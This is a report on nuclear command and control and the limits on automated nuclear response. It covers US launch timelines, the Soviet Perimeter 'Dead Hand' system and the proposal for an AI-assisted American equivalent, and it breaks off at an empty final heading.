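# Limits on automated nuclear response: yield, targets and human authorisation

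## How a nuclear response is triggered, and where limits can be set

A nuclear response is the firing of nuclear weapons by a state that has suffered a nuclear attack or believes one is on its way. Every nuclear-armed state has some arrangement of sensors, communication links, procedures and people for deciding whether to fire and carrying out the decision, usually called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the American version consists, by some estimates, of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. It has to meet two conflicting demands, which Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe as the "always/never" requirement: a presidential order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off by accident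 or without an order.

Machines have long done part of the work of triggering a nuclear response. Strictly, an automated response comes from a system that, once switched on, can launch nuclear weapons without further human action. In a semi-automated response, machines check conditions and pass on authority, but a person must still act to launch. Even where people make every decision, a state may plan to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack, which raises a related worry about haste. The danger in all these cases is an accidental launch, meaning any launch that no real attack or valid order warrants. The term covers technical accidents, unauthorised acts and mistaken launches, in which officials properly order a strike, or a system properly triggers one, in response to a false warning.

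### From sensor to launch

Most of the public detail concerns the United States. A response there would begin when satellites detect the infrared glow of a missile's engines. Ground radars detect the missile some minutes later but give a better idea of where it will land. The American system checks whether the two agree, a practice known as "dual phenomenology", because sensors that work on different physical principles are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, staff combine the data with intelligence and confirm them by voice with the sensor sites. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, then judges whether North America is under attack.

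*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives timings in minutes for the whole sequence in an attack by Russian land-based missiles. Blair served as a missile launch officer in the 1970s and spent much of his later career criticising the system.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
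| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president and gather advisers on a call |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and transmit launch signals |
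| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

In this reconstruction, the president has about seven minutes to think. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. Analysts reach these figures by starting with the incoming missile's half-hour flight and subtracting the time they think detection, briefing and firing will take. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, estimates that launching takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines.

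In Blair's sequence in the table, the briefing begins before the ground radars have detected anything, so the president would start weighing a reply on satellite data alone. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a stricter rule, under which an alert goes out only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The two accounts may define an alert differently. Much of the procedure is secret, so it is hard to tell from outside.

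The half-hour applies to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which Russia and the United States would fire from their own territory, but submarines can fire from much closer. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress of where to put a new missile, estimated that warheads from Soviet submarines near the American coast would take 5 to 10 minutes to reach coastal targets such as Washington, and 8 to 15 to reach the central United States. Comparing those times with Blair's table shows that a warhead could hit Washington before the president's briefing had finished. A U.S. Senate committee print from about the same time warned that submarine missiles could destroy a large part of the ground sensors and command posts, so the full warning system would work for only a short period.

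Newer weapons shorten the timetable further. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast would probably reach their targets undetected. Cortino and Murphy expect hypersonic gliders, which are harder to track than ordinary missiles, to leave much less time for a decision.

### Firing on warning, or riding out the attack

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. American officials usually say "launch under attack". The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave both terms the same definition during the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, but the second term sounds like a later launch. The alternative to launching on warning is to ride out the attack, which means absorbing it, establishing what has happened, and replying with whatever survives.

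Nuclear weapons differ in how well they would survive an attack. Submarines at sea are hard to find, and bombers can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. A missile in a silo cannot move, the enemy knows where it is, and by 1981 the growing accuracy of Soviet missiles had convinced Congress and the Pentagon that even hardened silos were becoming vulnerable. Launching a silo missile before the attack lands would save it from destruction, but nobody can call it back. Around 1960, before the first American missile-warning radars were ready, government analysts doubted that US doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on warning data alone.

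Documents from the National Security Archive show that American officials disagreed about launch on warning for decades. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1970 that the prospect of a launch on warning would make an attack on American silos risky and unattractive for Moscow. In office he supported putting the option into the war plan. Robert McNamara, who ran the Pentagon under Kennedy, opposed it. By one witness's account, he told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in charge, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive. William Odom of Carter's White House staff wrote in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would strike silos the Soviets had already emptied. The Reagan administration would not commit itself irrevocably to launch on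 warning, but it wanted Soviet planners to remain unsure how the United States would respond.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that firing at once would sacrifice little in purely military terms compared with firing later. It was concerned that the president would have to decide within a few minutes, using data from remote sensors. It added that no safeguard would remove the possibility of launching when there was no attack or failing to launch when the attack was real. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the prompt option reply that a president is free to wait and would be unlikely to interpret ambiguous data as an all-out attack.

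Soviet and Russian practice is harder to document, but the National Security Archive considers Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 a strong sign that Russia plans to launch on warning. China appears to be acquiring the means to do the same. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) highlights the Pentagon's claim that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. The Pentagon also believes that China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos, but Korda's team has not been able to corroborate this from commercial satellite images.

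Fear of losing its leadership can also push a government to decide faster or to arrange in advance for a reply to go ahead without it. Where one person holds the authority to launch, an enemy might prevent any reply by killing that person or cutting the links to the missiles. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automated retaliation system, with this danger in mind. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, a 2022 North Korean law says that a strike is to follow "automatically and immediately", on a plan decided beforehand, if an attack endangers the leader's command and control. In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, the analyst Ankit Panda suggests that the clause may mean that a senior official, rather than a machine, would authorise the strike if Kim Jong Un were dead.

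### What exactly is automatic

People use the word "automation" for several different tasks, which causes much confusion. Warning is the most automated of these tasks. Saltini and colleagues explain that the system generates an alert by itself when a heat signature or a trajectory crosses a preset threshold, and that software merges the sensor data to characterise the threat.

Some of those alerts will be wrong, because the sensors have to pick out a launch against a background of aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, examines a 2011 US Strategic Command document that treats the rate of anomalous reports as something operators can adjust but never eliminate. Setting that rate is a policy decision. American commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster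 warning of short-range missiles fired at forces overseas, since the warning mainly lets people protect themselves. For an attack on North America, the document requires warning that is timely and unambiguous.

Planning is also partly automatic. Command-centre software calculates trajectories and impact times, then shows leaders their options and the likely consequences. Strategic Command wants artificial intelligence to speed up such work. Its former commander, General Anthony Cotton, called AI central to modernising its data processing and decision support, but insisted that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use.

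Machines can also pass on authority. The United States has a limited form of this, in which software composes an authenticated launch message within moments of a human decision. A more extensive design would transfer the authority itself, giving a lower-ranking crew permission to launch when sensors indicated that the leadership was gone.

Saltini and colleagues write that American systems process information, suggest options and carry out what people have authorised, but do not make the launch decision. However, the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1981 that a government could decide in advance how to respond to a given type of attack and have that response "wired into" the missile force. The Office regarded this as a question of national policy, since the technology posed no great obstacle.

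The standard terms for the human role come from debates about autonomous weapons in general. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* uses the Pentagon's definition, in which a human is "in the loop" when a weapon needs a person to select and authorise its targets. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but the weapon does not wait for approval. Most nuclear-armed states have endorsed some form of human control over nuclear use. The phrase "human control" leaves open how much the human can check. Someone who must approve a launch may have only a software-generated display to go on, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

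### Targets, yield and fallout

Counterforce targeting aims at an enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons and their command. The Department of Defense lists bomber and submarine bases, missile silos, air defences, command centres and weapons stores as typical examples. Countervalue targeting, in ordinary usage, aims at cities, population or the economy. The department's definition instead refers to industries, resources and institutions that contribute to the war effort. Both terms classify targets by what they are, regardless of who lives nearby. For example, the main American nuclear command centre is a counterforce target on the department's definition, but it is inside the Pentagon, across the river from Washington.

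Counterforce attacks also tend to need many warheads. To estimate the chance of destroying a target, planners multiply the probability that a warhead arrives and explodes there by the probability that it then does enough damage. If both probabilities are 0.8, for illustration, one warhead has a 64 per cent chance of destroying the target, and two independent warheads have an 87 per cent chance. A planner who wants to be fairly sure of destroying a silo will therefore assign it two.

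The yield of a nuclear weapon is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. "Low yield" has no agreed upper limit but usually means a few kilotons or less. In the report Korda reviews, the Pentagon uses "below 10 kilotons" for the low-yield warhead it thinks China is seeking. Some writers set the limit near 20 kilotons, which would make the Hiroshima bomb a low-yield weapon.

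Damage grows more slowly than yield. The distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure rises roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a weapon with eight times the yield reaches only twice as far and covers four times the area. For the same reason, a warhead that lands closer to its target needs far less yield to destroy it. The Department of Defense's techniques for reducing unintended damage include lower yields, better accuracy and using several small weapons in place of one large one.

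Choosing the burst height is another of those techniques. In an airburst, the weapon explodes high enough that the fireball does not touch the ground. In a ground burst, it explodes at or near the surface, and the fireball draws up soil and debris, which mix with the radioactive products of the explosion and drift downwind. The material that lands within about a day is called local fallout, and it can kill people who were too far away to feel the blast. The department notes that airbursts can prevent any significant fallout, but they are less suited to destroying deeply buried or heavily hardened targets, as many counterforce targets are.

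### Three limits and three effects

A state worried about its own nuclear response going wrong could limit yield, by assigning only small warheads to the forces that would fire first. It could also limit the types of target, by leaving cities and industry out of the plan, or require human authorisation, with people making decisions and running checks before launch. Officials set yield and target limits mostly in peacetime, when they choose warheads and write war plans. The requirement for human authorisation applies during the few minutes in Blair's table between the first satellite report and the launch.

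These limits can affect how likely a mistaken launch is, how many people it would kill directly, and how likely it is to escalate into a larger war, whose death toll would depend on everything both sides fired afterwards. A single limit may affect more than one of these, and may lower one while raising another.

The arguments also come from separate bodies of work. Writing on human authorisation deals directly with false alarms and with machines in the chain of command. Writing on small warheads and military targets is mostly about nuclear strikes in general, often ones that leaders order deliberately, so applying it to an automated system or a mistaken launch extends it in a way its authors did not always have in mind.

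## Perimeter, the Soviet semi-automatic retaliation system

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, so that it could still launch its missiles after an attack had killed or cut off everyone authorised to give the order. Almost everything publicly known about the system comes from the recollections of former Soviet officers. They have described its operation in step-by-step detail, but they disagree about whether a person had to act before the missiles launched.

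### Why the Soviet Union wanted it

The first Soviet missiles could not have retaliated quickly. They stood on duty without warheads, which a separate branch of the military had to fetch from storage and fit once an order arrived (Podvig, 2025, *False alarms and incidents*). Orders came down the ordinary chain of command by cable or radio, so an enemy might have stopped them by destroying a few headquarters. In 1967 the Soviet Union began work on Signal, a system for sending about 30 ready-made orders from headquarters to missile units. In 1974 the defence ministry ordered the development of a rocket that could broadcast launch orders from the air, which became the core of Perimeter.

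Soviet officers of that period were worried about an American first strike. Varfolomei Korobushin had been a deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles, and had been responsible for its control systems. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records a 1992 interview in which he said the main objective was to be able to launch as soon as sensors detected an American attack. Satellites would detect the missiles about 30 minutes before impact, radar would confirm their course about 14 minutes before the first one landed, and an order from Moscow would take 13 seconds to reach every launch site. He thought this left enough time to launch even if the leaders spent more than ten minutes deciding.

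His arithmetic works for missiles fired from the United States, but others could arrive much sooner. A review that Slate quoted in 2007 traced Perimeter to the fear that American submarine missiles could destroy Moscow within 13 minutes. In December 1983 the United States also began placing accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners then expected only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact, according to *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009). Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence adviser who sat in on Korobushin's interview, said that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. Work on Perimeter's rocket had started nearly ten years before the Pershings arrived, so they cannot be the original reason for the system, but they made the problem it was meant to solve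 more urgent just before it entered service, in January 1985 by most accounts.

### The conditions for a launch

Thompson describes the process as a series of if/then tests. Thompson's main informant was Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped build Perimeter. Much of the mechanical detail comes from *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system.

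In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, would switch Perimeter on by sending a coded message from its war room to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contained part of the unlock codes that the General Staff normally withheld to prevent lower ranks from launching without authority. Ground sensors then monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system tested whether the bunker still had a working link to the General Staff. If it did, and no further sign of attack followed for between 15 minutes and an hour, Perimeter shut down, on the assumption that officials were still alive to order a counterattack themselves. If there was no working link, authority to launch passed immediately to whoever was on duty in the bunker.

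A buried low-frequency antenna would carry a launch order from the bunker to sites up to 600 miles away, where command rockets were kept in hardened silos or on mobile launchers. These rockets would fly for about half an hour over the missile fields, broadcasting the order and the unlock codes, and the nuclear missiles below would fire without any action by their crews. On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military rehearsed this sequence. A rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed an order to an SS-18, a long-range missile based in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both flights and saw nothing unusual in them.

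Each step protects against a particular error and has weaknesses of its own:

| Step | Error it guards against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The General Staff switches the system on | A peacetime launch after an earthquake or equipment fault | Leaders mistake an exercise or false alarm for a crisis, or leave the system on afterwards |
| Sensors register a nuclear explosion | Firing because of a radar or satellite error | A terrorist bomb or a third country's attack gives the same readings as an American one |
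| Links to the General Staff are dead | Firing while leaders can still decide for themselves | A cyberattack, overload or breakdown cuts the links while the leaders are alive |
| The bunker crew decides to launch | A launch triggered by machinery alone | The crew knows little beyond what the system reports |
| Command rockets broadcast the coded order | Failure to retaliate because the attack has wrecked the ground network | No crew at the missiles can question a wrong order |

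The first safeguard depends on what officials count as a crisis. Asked whether an earthquake might trigger the system, Korobushin answered only that it was off and that the military would activate it in a crisis. Yet Kataev said in the same interview that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and had kept someone on duty every night. If the General Staff had taken the same view once Perimeter was ready, it could have left the system on for years.

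The sensors are less prone to false alarms than radar, because they respond to explosions on Soviet soil, which few other events resemble. Korobushin listed the triggers as light, radioactivity and air pressure, while Thompson lists seismic shock, radiation and air pressure. An earthquake produces no radiation and a reactor accident produces no blast wave, so a system that required all three signals should reject both. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, also considers meteorites. Each year about eight explode with at least a kiloton of energy, and about one with at least 20 kilotons. In October 1990 American satellites registered such an explosion over the Pacific as a possible nuclear one, and the Department of Defense took several months to establish what it was. A meteorite should also fail a test for radioactivity, but outsiders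 do not know exactly how Perimeter combined its readings.

A real nuclear explosion that the United States did not cause is a more serious problem. Barrett uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an unwanted event. In one of his scenarios, Russia has switched Perimeter on during a standoff with NATO, and terrorists set off one bomb near Washington and another near Moscow two minutes later. The Moscow explosion triggers the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. The officer on duty has felt the blast and sees on his console that every condition is met, but he does not know about the Washington explosion.

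Satellites and radar seldom fail together, but an explosion in the capital is likely to destroy communications there too. A single event can therefore satisfy two of the conditions, so the second adds much less protection than it seems to. Barrett thinks an attack by a third country such as China could be especially dangerous because it would probably combine explosions with attacks on communications. He adds that weapons designed to disable electronics could have a similar effect, because a crew that knew the United States had them might interpret a communications failure as the start of a nuclear strike.

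As Thompson describes it, the timer runs only while the links are working, and authority passes to the crew immediately when they fail, so the waiting period does not help here either.

### Whether a person had to act

Blair's 1993 article gave the impression that the system was nearly independent of humans. He wrote that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". A New York Times report, reprinted in the Roanoke Times (1993), said that the system, if it existed, would be the first known case of a machine made ready to launch nuclear weapons. Some American intelligence officials doubted Blair's account because it lacked supporting evidence. Robert Gates, who had recently run the CIA, said his instinct was that the Russians would not do such a thing, but he was wary of ruling it out after other surprises about their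 military.

In his interview ten months earlier, Korobushin had gone further than Blair. He said the system would automatically launch all remaining missiles even if every command centre and every leader were gone, and that nobody needed to push a button.

Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, contradicted him in September 1993, telling the same interviewer that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors that would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. His institute's director and the party secretary in charge of military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, apparently while he was chief of the General Staff, turned it down, and the trigger "was never realized". Surikov said that Korobushin, as an adviser, had persuaded Akhromeyev to reject it.

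Other insiders mostly support Surikov on this point. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on strategy, said in 1992 that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Kataev said that Dead Hand was operational by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic, because someone had to switch it on. Yarynich told Thompson that designers had proposed several fully automatic systems before 1985 and that the high command had refused them all. He stressed that with Perimeter, the people in the bunker "can" launch if there have been explosions and all communications are broken.

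The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet arsenal, describes that crew most concretely, as three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker who would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets. He says the Soviets also drew up a fully automatic version and concluded that it was crazy. Blair later changed his wording. In a 2003 article that Slate quotes, he called the network's purpose "semi-automatic retaliation", and Slate reports that a person had to make the final push.

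On balance, this testimony supports a semi-automated system. Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design, and Yarynich and Hoffman describe the same division of work between machine and crew. Korobushin's account remains hard to explain, especially if he was the person who stopped the automatic version. He may have meant that nobody at the missiles had to push a button, which would fit Blair's account of the command rockets bypassing local crews. The text of his interview is also a summary that a colleague of the interviewer prepared from notes, and Hines and colleagues warn that their records vary in detail and completeness.

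Even if a crew was always required, it is unclear how much of a check it provided. Blair's "mechanical procedures" and Yarynich's "can" might describe the same people, since an officer who is free in principle to refuse may still have been trained to follow a checklist. Thompson pressed Yarynich on this. The person in the bunker might be a senior minister or a 25-year-old just out of the academy, isolated underground, with every indicator showing that the country had been destroyed. Yarynich said he could not tell whether he would push the button. Automation bias would be strong, because the crew would have no other source to check the display against.

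### Whether it made a mistaken launch less likely

Thompson reports that both Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, defended Perimeter as a safety device. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning and fears he will be dead in ten minutes has a reason to fire at once. If he knows that retaliation will follow whatever happens to him, he can switch Perimeter on and wait. If the warning was caused by a flock of geese, no explosion follows and the system stands down. Zheleznyakov said the point was to cool down "hotheads and extremists" on his own side.

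This would also explain why Moscow kept the system secret. The system could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it, and George Shultz, secretary of state for most of the Reagan years, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. Even the lead Soviet arms negotiator of the time said nobody had told him. If the system was meant to restrain Soviet generals and leaders, only they needed to know about it. Barrett likewise suggests that its most important audience may have been Russian.

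The central claim is correct but limited. It is much easier to confirm that a nuclear weapon has exploded in Russia than that one is on its way from North Dakota. The sunlight that caused a false alarm in Soviet satellites in 1983 could not have shaken the ground or raised radiation levels. A leader who actually waited for explosions would be protected from most of the errors that have produced false alarms.

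However, Perimeter guaranteed only that an order would get out, and did not protect the missiles that were supposed to receive it. A leader who waited would still lose whatever the first strike destroyed, and the vulnerability of silos is one of the main reasons for launching on warning. Korobushin said that Soviet silos were hardened well beyond American ones, and mobile missiles were harder to find, so part of the force would probably have survived. But Surikov said that truly knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could absorb an attack and respond effectively, and that the basic Soviet posture was therefore to strike first. Korobushin denied that anyone on his side was capable of starting a nuclear war.

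There is also little evidence that Perimeter replaced faster options. Korobushin described a command system built to fire while the enemy's missiles were still in the air, with silos that could be ready in 60 seconds. He asked why else the country would have spent billions of roubles on it. Putin's remarks in 2018 suggest that Russia still plans to launch on warning. In Thompson's account, neither Yarynich nor Zheleznyakov gave an example of a leader who switched Perimeter on during an alert and then waited.

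If a state keeps both Perimeter and the option to launch on warning, Perimeter reduces the risk of a mistaken launch on warning but adds the risk of its own mistaken launch. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a mistaken launch on warning in a serious crisis is 1 in 1,000, and that having Perimeter halves it to 1 in 2,000. Perimeter then lowers the total risk only if the chance of its own mistaken launch in that crisis is below 1 in 2,000. Nobody outside Russia can confidently estimate either the risk removed or the risk added. Barrett reports that at least one school of thought considers Dead Hand less dangerous than launch on warning, but he says the benefit depends on Russian leaders trusting the system and on it producing few false indications of attack. He also notes that keeping it on in calm periods would create an unnecessary risk.

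The human crew complicates the argument further, because leaders must believe the crew will fire before they feel free to wait, yet the crew must be willing not to fire if it is to catch a mistake. The more independent judgement the officers in the bunker have, the less certain retaliation is, and the less the system reassures the hotheads it was meant to calm.

The United States also sought to guarantee retaliation, but it relied more on people and less on machinery. It had its own command rockets and explosion sensors, but Thompson reports that it never combined them into one retaliation system because it feared accidents. From 1961 to 1990 it kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, whose crew could order a launch if the ground command posts were destroyed. Thompson calls this aircraft the American equivalent of Perimeter. Its crew could presumably learn more about what had happened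 than officers in a sealed bunker, though they too would have been acting without the president. Blair used the term "doomsday machine" in the American case for the authority given to military commanders in advance to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### Yield and targets

Blair, Korobushin, Surikov and Yarynich mention no limit on the yield or targets of the weapons that Perimeter would release. Their accounts suggest a full-scale strike. Korobushin spoke of launching all the missiles left in the arsenal, and Blair described a massive salvo, with the command rockets transmitting directly to the modern types of intercontinental missile. The designers could in principle have limited the strike by fitting receivers only to missiles with small warheads or with military targets, but nobody has reported that they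 did.

Soviet planning makes such a limit unlikely. Korobushin said that the military never planned or practised selective strikes and intended to answer any American use of nuclear weapons, however small, with full force. When he suggested exercises with limited strikes, Akhromeyev rejected the idea. Planners sized their retaliatory forces to destroy 40 to 45 per cent of the American economy, a countervalue measure of unacceptable damage. These statements concern Soviet nuclear strategy as a whole rather than Perimeter specifically, but Korobushin gave no hint that Perimeter was an exception.

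A mistaken launch through Perimeter would therefore probably have been close to the worst possible one. The Soviet Union seems to have required human authorisation, from a few officers underground, but not to have limited yield or targets.

### Perimeter since the Cold War

Russia inherited the system and appears to have kept it. In 1993 Blair wrote that the Russians were spending heavily on modernising it. Ten years later he reported that a command post inside Kosvinsky mountain in the Urals had recently come into use. Its low-frequency radio could reach distant forces through the granite, and he considered the post the critical link in the Dead Hand network.

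In 2009 Thompson told ABC News that Perimeter was still in place but on lower alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). Yarynich believed engineers were continually upgrading it, and was no longer sure whether the crew would use a button or some kind of key. The Russian arms expert Pavel Podvig called it "just another cog in the machine". Some other coverage from that year, such as IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, relies on Thompson's article and so adds little independent evidence.

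In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed to a Russian newspaper that Perimeter was operational. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, warned that it might become ineffective after the United States left the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Putin had urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control however modern it already was, though he did not name Perimeter in the remarks it quotes. In 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, referred to the Dead Hand in an online exchange with Donald Trump, who replied that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

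Medvedev's remark was a threat and gave no technical information. Russia has not said publicly whether it still keeps Perimeter switched off in normal times, what a crew would now see before deciding, or whether the modernised version still needs a crew.

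## The proposal for an American "dead hand", and an experiment on automated threats

A few Americans have admired Perimeter. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons may soon leave a president too little time to respond to an attack, and that the United States might therefore need an automated response based on artificial intelligence. Adam Lowther, a deterrence researcher, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired colonel, had recently worked on courses about nuclear command for the Air Force.

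Most specialists who responded thought the proposal was dangerous. But the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz later found some evidence that people are more inclined to give in to a nuclear threat when a machine would carry it out. If so, a government could have a reason to automate even if doing so made an accidental launch more likely.

### The argument from shorter attack times

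Lowther and McGiffin divide a nuclear response into detecting an attack, deciding what to do, and directing forces to do it. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States, and missiles cut this to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Hypersonic gliders can manoeuvre and hide their target until the last few seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout routes, so radar may miss them. An enemy could use them to knock out parts of the command system before the main attack.

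Soviet submarine missiles could have reached Washington about as quickly in the early 1980s, so six minutes is less of a change than it sounds. Lowther and McGiffin argue more convincingly that future warnings may be too vague to act on, or may not come at all.

They considered three other remedies:

- The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It would have to accept many deaths, the possible loss of its leaders and damage to its arsenal, and to rewrite a modernisation plan with an expected cost of $494 billion over ten years.
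- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Lowther and McGiffin called this antithetical to American values, but possibly more acceptable than the destruction of American society.
- It could place missiles near its adversaries, so that they had as little time as Washington, and hope that shared fear would lead to arms control. If one power refused to negotiate, the result might be an arms race.

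They did not reject any of these outright. They said that every option carried significant risk, that artificial intelligence was "no panacea", and that they mainly wanted the country to address the problem somehow. But Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, thought they clearly favoured the automated system.

### Manual and automatic modes

In the 2019 version, the president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. The system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved options and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin said this would go far beyond Perimeter, because the system would determine the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat.

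They gave more detail five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. After an election, in peacetime, the new president would review a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into the system. It would have two modes. In manual mode, it would speed up the warning process and show the president the option closest to the one chosen earlier, but the president would still decide. In automatic mode, it would match an incoming attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary.

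Automatic mode is an automated response in the strict sense, but people would keep some roles. The president would choose the responses and decide when to switch modes. Several algorithms of different design would perform each task that used artificial intelligence, and their outputs would have to match before the data moved forward. If the outputs differed, a person would have to step in.

This design would leave some decisions to artificial intelligence, although Lowther and McGiffin say that it avoids giving AI decision-making authority. The president would choose the response to each scenario in advance, but the system would decide whether an attack was happening and which scenario it most resembled. Suppose the president had prepared one response to a few missiles aimed at a military base and another to the start of an all-out attack. Five missiles heading towards Washington might fit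 either scenario, and the two responses could differ by hundreds of warheads. A president deciding at the time would also know things that no scenario had included, such as whether the other government had just called to say the launch was a mistake.

The proposal for an American "dead hand" makes a reasonable complaint about the current procedure. According to the proposal, presidents do not take part in regular nuclear command exercises, so a president would first face the decision in a real attack. Manual mode, or simply having the president practise, would address this without any automatic launch.

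Neither version of the proposal limits the yield or the targets of the response. A president could assign a single low-yield strike on a military base to one scenario and a full-scale strike to another, or a full-scale strike to every scenario. Apparently no one has explicitly proposed confining an automated response to low-yield weapons or to military targets. Lowther and McGiffin wrote in 2019 that an adversary must expect a "devastating response" to a nuclear launch, and a system restricted to a few small warheads would not deliver one by itself.

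### Whether the United States needs it

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, argued in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that the new Russian weapons had changed little. He pointed out that Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long flight, so leaders would have more time but know less about where it would land. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could threaten ports but not inland targets such as an air base in Nebraska. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades.

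His point about the glider seems to contradict Cortino and Murphy, who expect such weapons to leave much less time for a decision. They may be thinking of different parts of the process. Satellites would detect the rocket that launches the glider, so the first warning would come as early as for an ICBM. But a glider flies lower than a ballistic missile, so ground radars would detect it later. A president might gain time by acting on satellite data alone, but would lose some by waiting for radar to confirm it.

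The critics' main argument is that the United States does not need to respond within minutes. Horowitz told Field that a country with a secure second strike, meaning forces that could retaliate after any attack, can tolerate some variation in speed because it can always respond later. American missile submarines are the clearest example, since some are always at sea. Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike means a first strike has already happened. That is true, but automation would not stop missiles already in flight. If it failed to deter an attack, its main benefit would be to launch the silo missiles before they were destroyed and to get an order out while the command system still worked.

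The critics' argument depends on submarines staying hidden. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said on *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, that he was "profoundly worried" that better sensors and data analysis would make submarines detectable, perhaps within 5 to 10 years. Pranay Vaddi, who had run arms control policy at the National Security Council, did not think this was close. If McGuire is right, the case for responding quickly will become stronger.

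But McGuire opposed automating the American chain of command, saying it would add "substantial risk for minimal benefit". The United States has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders, and he was confident that its forces would carry out a valid order. In his view, Russia has an automated system because it trusts its people less. The former Soviet officers who described Perimeter put more weight on the danger of losing the leadership. On either explanation, the United States has less to gain from automation than Russia.

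There are also cheaper ways to protect the president's ability to decide. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, more backup facilities, and restoring mid-air refuelling to the next presidential aircraft so it could stay airborne longer. He also mentioned sealed letters for submarine captains to open if the government had been destroyed. British prime ministers already write such letters. The letters contain decisions made in advance, as Lowther and McGiffin want, but a captain has to read and carry them out.

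### Whether it could tell a real attack from a false one

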